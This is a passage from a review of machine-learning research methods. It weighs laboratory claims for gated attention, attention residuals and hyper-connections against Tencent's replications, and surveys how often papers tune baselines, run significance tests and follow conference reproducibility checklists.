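| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0080 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0080 | Diverged | 7.078 |

The gate helped in every row, but by very different amounts. In the 28-layer model, the improvement shrank from 1.3% to 0.8% when training was almost nine times as long. The largest improvements came where the baseline trained poorly. Even at the lower learning rate, the 48-layer baseline barely improved when its data increased from 400 billion to 1 trillion tokens. The longer run used batches four times as large, so it took fewer steps, and unsuitable settings may explain part of the gate's 3.6% lead there.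 The gate's tolerance of high learning rates is useful, but it is a different benefit from a lower loss when both designs have good settings.

### Attention residuals at Moonshot

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so later layers receive all earlier outputs with equal weight. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot, replaces the total with a weighted average, with separate weights for each layer and token. A version that needs fewer computing resources groups layers into blocks and weights the blocks instead of the individual layers.

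The Moonshot team compared the full and block versions with ordinary transformers at five model sizes. jiufengblog's *Attention Residuals* gives the fitted loss curves, where C is compute, as 1.891 × C^(−0.057) for the baseline and 1.865 × C^(−0.057) for the full version. Because the exponents are equal, the baseline needs (1.891/1.865)^(1/0.057), or 1.27, times as much compute to match the full version's loss. It needs 1.25 times as much to match the block version's. A reduction in loss of only 1.4% can therefore be equivalent to using about a quarter more compute. The block version's exponent was −0.058, but a difference in the last digit is no evidence that its lead grows with scale.

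The Kimi Team also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The block version beat the baseline on all nine tests, by 2.7 points on average. The largest gain was 7.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with only 198 questions. That gain is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so the agreement between tests is better evidence than any single score. However, all nine results come from the same two trained models.

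### Hyper-connections at DeepSeek

Hyper-connections replace the running total with several parallel ones, called streams. Each layer reads a mixture of the streams and writes its output back to them, and a small table of learned weights mixes the streams. In *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that this mixing can make training unstable. A 30-block model mixes the streams 60 times, so if each table amplifies the numbers by 14%, the total amplification is 1.14⁶⁰, or about 2,600. They measured peak amplification of about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters.

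To fix this, they make the weights non-negative and require every row and column of the table to add up to 1. Suppose two streams hold the values 5 and 1, and each keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's. The values become 4.6 and 1.4, and the total is still 6. With this constraint, the largest amplification was about 1.6.

Xie and colleagues compared an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the original hyper-connections and their constrained version, each with 27 billion parameters and trained on 262 billion tokens. They list one learning rate for each model size, not one for each design. The average scores on eight tests were 53.1%, 56.7% and 57.6%, respectively. The constrained version's final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's. At 3 and 9 billion parameters, its lead was similar or slightly larger.

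The new weights amount to about 15 million parameters, or 0.4% of those active for each token, so size isn't a plausible explanation for the gain. Training took 6.7% longer. If loss falls with compute as it did in Moonshot's curves, 6.7% more compute would lower a loss of 2 by about 0.007, a third of the measured gain. The design therefore seems worth the extra training time, although a baseline trained for equal time would have tested this directly.

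### Why the same designs failed at Tencent

All three designs did much worse in the Tencent study by Zhao and colleagues, which trained every model with one shared recipe:

| Design | Result in the laboratory's own tests | Result at Tencent, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | Perplexity 4.4% lower in the 15-billion-parameter model | Within noise (+0.26 points, combined with QK-Norm) |
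| Attention residuals | +2.7 points on nine tests | −6.1 points |
| Hyper-connections | +3.6 points on eight tests; +4.5 with the constraint | −2.0 points; diverged at 3 billion |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that attention residuals and hyper-connections may help only in much larger models. For hyper-connections, this doesn't fit DeepSeek's results well. The constrained design already helped in DeepSeek's smallest model, which had 612 million active parameters and trained on 39 billion tokens. That takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, compared with about 1.7 × 10²⁰ for the Tencent models. Moonshot also found gains at all five sizes in its scaling experiments.

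Differences in the designs are a more likely cause. Zhao and colleagues left the input-side mixing of streams out of their version of hyper-connections because their shared code had no place for it. In DeepSeek's ablation, mixing between streams alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for the complete design. The Tencent version also lacked the constraint, and DeepSeek found the original design unstable too.

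The failure of attention residuals seems even more likely to come from the variant or the code. If a layer weights all earlier outputs equally, its input is the ordinary running total divided by a constant. A Pre-Norm layer rescales its input anyway, so the division makes no difference. The full design can therefore reproduce an ordinary transformer, and a sound version should not perform much worse. But the Tencent model's loss was 13% higher than the baseline's, which on Moonshot's curve is equivalent to cutting training compute by almost nine-tenths. Zhao and colleagues changed only the connection after attention, and this may remove the design's ability to reproduce an ordinary transformer.

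For the gate, the training recipe may matter more. Tencent's highest learning rate was 0.0003, compared with 0.004 or more in Qwen's tests of ordinary transformers, so the baseline had little of the instability that the gate helps to prevent. Zhao and colleagues also describe a "per-head" gate. If that means one value for each head, Qwen's results suggest a smaller effect. In Qwen's 48-layer model, such a gate lowered perplexity by 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for a gate on every number. The Tencent study did not test the gate without QK-Norm, and its single run can't rule out a modest benefit.

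The Tencent results are therefore weak evidence against the designs that the laboratories tested.

### What adoption proves and what it hides

A laboratory has strong reasons to check a design before building it into its main model, because a failed training run can waste a lot of money. Adoption therefore shows that the design trains stably at that scale and that the laboratory found its cost acceptable, but not how much the design contributed to the model's performance.

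Claims that a large model uses a particular architecture also need checking. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, used hyper-connections, but Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek cite V3 as an example of a model with ordinary connections and based their experimental models on it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the later V4 series uses the constrained version of hyper-connections. Sebastian Raschka points out in *Attention Residuals* that the released version of Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter model has ordinary connections, and that the team tested attention residuals in a separate experiment.

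Moonshot adopted attention residuals in Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the company said training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. The company credited this to attention residuals, a new form of attention, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods. If attention residuals still improve efficiency by a factor of 1.25 and the gains multiply, the other changes account for a factor of 2. Checking that split would require training versions of the model that each lack one change.

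Use by a second team is somewhat better evidence, because that team has less reason to favour the design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses the block version of attention residuals. Its developers kept a learned scale in the normalization step because it improved results in their own experiments, so they tested details of the design rather than simply copying it.

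The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of information about designs that laboratories tried and dropped. Wang and colleagues complain that public reports rarely say which ideas failed or why. Suppose a laboratory tests 40 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of looking helpful. About two will pass, and a reader who sees only those two can't tell that they were picked from 40. Repeating the test at a larger scale would remove most of these false positives, but only the laboratory knows how many designs failed at each stage. ArchSpace asks contributors to record failed trials for this reason.

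Adoption by large laboratories doesn't show which of two successful designs is better. DeepSeek and Moonshot have replaced the same part of the transformer in different ways, and each company's main published comparison is with the standard version of that part. To choose between them, researchers would need to train both on the same data and tune each separately.

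## Surveys of published papers: how often baselines are tuned

Re-evaluations mostly cover suspect fields, so they can't show how common weak baselines are in general. Several groups have instead surveyed what authors do, by reading their papers or asking them.

### Sixty-four papers on LoRA

To see how often earlier researchers had run sweeps like theirs, Lee and colleagues collected 64 papers that proposed an improvement to LoRA and used plain LoRA as a baseline. Of these, 54 had appeared at major conferences or in journals, 6 were preprints with more than 40 citations, and 4 were recent preprints. They left out papers without experiments on text-generating language models.

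They counted a learning rate or batch size as tuned only if the authors had tried at least three values for plain LoRA. Tuning the new method alone didn't qualify. For rank, two values were enough. Their list of papers gives these totals:

| Setting varied for plain LoRA | Papers, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 18 |
| Batch size | 2 |
| Rank | 40 |
| All three | 1 |

The other 46 papers (72%) did not sweep the baseline's learning rate. Practice doesn't seem to be improving. Of the 28 papers with listed dates before 2025, 8 (29%) tuned the baseline's learning rate, compared with 10 of the 36 later ones (28%).

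The count is generous in that a sweep on a single model and task was enough to qualify. Many authors reported only their best result, so a reader can't tell whether the sweep had found a peak. But the count is also strict. Lee and colleagues describe the 46 papers as using a fixed learning rate, although the papers on LoRA-GA and MiLoRA each compared two settings. Tuning done only on older models such as RoBERTa didn't count. They also found some papers hard to classify and invite corrections.

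An untuned baseline leaves a claim unproven but doesn't make it false. The sweeps by Lee and colleagues can't show whether such claims fail more often than claims based on a tuned baseline, because eight of the nine variants they retested came from papers that didn't tune the learning rate for plain LoRA. The ninth, Init[AB], came from a paper that did, and it had no consistent advantage either. Results are mixed for two other variants whose papers tuned the baseline. LoRA-Pro beat tuned LoRA in a later study, while LoRA+ led by only one correct answer in the study by He and colleagues.

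A count of papers with fixed learning rates also doesn't show whether the fixed settings favour the baseline or the new design. A gain is easier to believe when they favour the baseline.

### Multimodal papers

Rheude and colleagues made a similar count before re-implementing their 19 methods for combining several kinds of data:

| Procedure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | 0% |
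| Tests of statistical significance | 0% |
| Cross-validation | 11% |
| Error bars | 21% |
| Comparison with a network that uses one kind of data | 82% |

Cross-validation divides the data into several parts and tests a model on each part in turn, after training it on the rest. It shows how much a result depends on how the data is divided.

They chose recent methods from leading conferences to cover several types of design, and preferred those with detailed descriptions or official code. They acknowledge they can't fully rule out personal bias in the selection. Because they preferred well-documented methods, the research they sampled may have been done more carefully than is typical in the field.

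Their table doesn't give the number of papers. If the sample was the 19 re-implemented methods, 11% is two papers and 21% is four, but no whole number of papers out of 19 rounds to 82%. They either surveyed more than 19 papers or left some out of the 82% row.

The 0% for tuning probably means that no paper reported a systematic search. Some tuning apparently took place, because Rheude and colleagues complain that authors did not tune the single-data networks as they tuned their own methods.

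### What authors said in 2019 and 2020

An older survey had more favourable results. For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) questioned researchers with papers at these two leading machine-learning conferences. About 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers had tuned hyperparameters, and most respondents had also tuned their baselines, typically about four.

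According to Varoquaux's summary of the survey, authors typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs, and almost half of those who tuned did so by hand. Fewer than 50 runs is enough to try three values for each of three hyperparameters in a full grid (27 runs), or two values for each of five (32 runs). The second grid wouldn't count as tuning under Lee and colleagues' rule.

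Authors typically reported about four results per model on each task, and about half used a different seed for each run. With four independent runs per model, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations between two models, so it will miss many smaller improvements.

The survey and the LoRA count measure different things, so they don't show that practice got worse. Authors in the survey described their own work and could call any adjustment tuning, while Lee and colleagues applied a fixed rule to published papers in one field. Only 35.6% of the NeurIPS authors and 48.6% of the ICLR authors replied to the survey. If 80% of the NeurIPS respondents tuned their models, the share among all NeurIPS authors surveyed could be from 28% to 93%, because nothing is known about those who didn't reply. Careful experimenters may also have been more willing to answer.

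### The reward for winning

Tuning a baseline takes time and can only make the new method look less impressive. *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley and colleagues, 2018) criticised a research culture that "emphasizes wins", meaning benchmark results where a new method beats earlier ones. Such a result helps a paper get published even if it doesn't show what caused the improvement.

Lin, in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), made the same complaint about research on search engines, and tested it on two recent papers. Both had used neural networks to rank news articles by their relevance to a query. Lin tuned a much older method that first ranks documents by the query words they contain, then searches again with extra words taken from the best matches. The scores are average precision, which is higher when relevant documents come nearer the top:

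| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Best older method, as published | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
| Best neural method, as published | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| Older method tuned by Lin | 0.2973 | 0.2991 |

The neural method's lead in the first paper disappeared on this measure, although it was still slightly ahead on the share of relevant documents among the first 20. In the second paper, the older method clearly beat the networks, mostly because of the second search. That paper had compared its networks only with simpler word-matching methods that lacked this step. When Lin tuned plain word matching, its score rose from 0.238 to 0.2528, still below the best network. Counting tuned baselines would not reveal that a paper had chosen weak ones, because a weak baseline can also be well tuned.

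Lin picked these two papers as examples and doesn't claim they are typical. He cites a broader 2009 survey by Armstrong and colleagues, which covered papers published between 1998 and 2008 on the same kind of search and found no evidence that results had improved over the decade. Individual papers had reported gains, but often over weak baselines, and techniques that improve a weak system often add little to a strong one.

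Confirmation bias is enough to explain the pattern, and Lin doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. Researchers who expect their method to win have little reason to keep searching for better baseline settings once it does.

Conferences have begun to reward work other than new methods. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that new insights from evaluating existing methods are as valuable as new methods. It also has a category for negative results, but these must be surprising and contradict a widely held view. As more re-evaluations find that tuned baselines catch up with newer methods, it may be harder for another such finding to meet that standard.

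### The cost of equal tuning

The usual defence is that small groups can't afford thorough searches. Bouthillier and Varoquaux also thought computing costs were the most likely reason for the small searches and few runs in their survey. Cost is a serious constraint for large models, such as those in the Tencent study, but Lin's older method has no network to train, so trying thousands of settings was easy.

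The defence is weaker for LoRA. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment on four consumer or four workstation graphics processors. Many of the surveyed authors also had the computation for extra runs, since 40 of the 64 papers compared plain LoRA at two or more ranks. Of those 40, 28 did not sweep plain LoRA's learning rate.

Limited computing power can explain why a team tries few settings, but not why it tries far more for the new design than for the baseline. A team with enough computing power for 31 runs could give 15 to the baseline and 16 to the new design, instead of one and 30. The new design would probably end up further from its best settings than it would with 30 runs, but it would no longer have a large advantage from extra tuning. A team that can't divide its runs this way can limit its claim to the settings it tested.

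Known results can also shorten a search. Lee and colleagues found that the ratio of each LoRA variant's best learning rate to plain LoRA's was broadly similar in two quite different experiments. LoRA-GA's best rate was less than a tenth of plain LoRA's in both. A team could use such ratios to decide where to start a short sweep for each method.

### What conference checklists require

Many conferences now make authors complete a checklist about their experiments. NeurIPS (2026) requires one with every paper and rejects papers that lack it without reviewing them. Authors must say whether they have given all the details needed to understand the results, including the hyperparameters and how they chose them. They must also say whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance.

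The guidelines, as reprinted in *Beyond IID* (2026), let authors answer yes to the second question if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for their main claims. Authors should also explain what varied between runs, such as the initial parameters or the data split. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) answered yes and explained that each seed changed the data, the splits and the randomness in training. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) answered no because it had not run hypothesis tests.

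Answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection if the authors justify it, and NeurIPS accepts the justification that error bars would take too much computation. Authors therefore have to disclose that evidence is missing, but they don't have to provide it.

Other checklists require more detail about tuning. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language processing conference, covers the exact number of runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter and the method of choosing values. The AAAI conference's checklist, as completed in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026), also covers the number of values tried and the use of statistical tests. The researchers answered no to the item on statistical tests.

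None of these questions is about whether the baseline had the same tuning budget as the new method. A team could describe a search of 500 configurations for its own network, copy the baseline's settings from an older paper, and still complete the checklist honestly.

A reader can't judge a small gain without knowing the number of runs and what changed between them. The choice between two styles of error bar may matter little, though, and some researchers doubt that the statistical rules help at all. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, calls the rules arbitrary and questions who benefits from the detailed instructions on error bars.

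### Whether the checklists changed practice

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each of the 52,328 papers with experiments, they recorded which of seven things it included: shared code, public data, a description of how the data was divided, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), and details of the hardware, software and experimental setup. The share of papers with at least five of these rose from 8% to 43%, and the share with code rose from 13% to 69%.

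To test whether checklists had contributed, they compared how fast reporting of each item was growing at each conference before and after the checklist was introduced. For ICLR, they used the introduction of an optional reproducibility statement instead. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, no more than would be expected by chance. The exception was reporting of hardware, which grew faster at all five conferences.

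This is only weak evidence that checklists had no effect. An item that most papers already include can't keep spreading at the same speed, and 91% of papers used public data by 2024. For ICML, the period after the checklist covered only two years. The method also misses a sudden jump, because neither trend includes a rise between the last year before the checklist and the first year with it.

Pineau reports, in slides on the NeurIPS reproducibility programme, that the share of the conference's papers linking to code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 75% in 2019, when the checklist began. A general move towards sharing code could explain much of this rise, since ICML had reached 67% in 2019, four years before it adopted a checklist. NeurIPS also introduced a policy on submitting code in 2019, which may have contributed.

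The NeurIPS trends are also more favourable than the overall result. Five of the seven became steeper, compared with 10 of 28 at the other four conferences. Reporting of the experimental setup, the item closest to hyperparameter tuning, had been falling by 0.8 percentage points a year at NeurIPS and then rose by 3.1 points a year. The trend for this item didn't become steeper at any of the other conferences. Five out of seven could easily be chance, but NeurIPS has had its checklist the longest, so an effect would be easiest to see there.

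A well-documented comparison can still be unfair. If the authors never tuned the baseline, anyone who runs their shared code will reproduce the same flaw. Coakley and colleagues did not count seeds, significance tests or tuned baselines, so their study can't update the 2019–2020 survey on those points.

*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers repeated runs and significance tests in a neighbouring field, the prediction of which parts of a program contain errors. The most common number of repetitions was one, in 26 studies, while six studies used 100. A single repetition didn't always mean a single trained model, because many of the studies used cross-validation, most often with ten parts. Of the 46 studies that ran multiple significance tests, 28 adjusted the threshold to allow for them.
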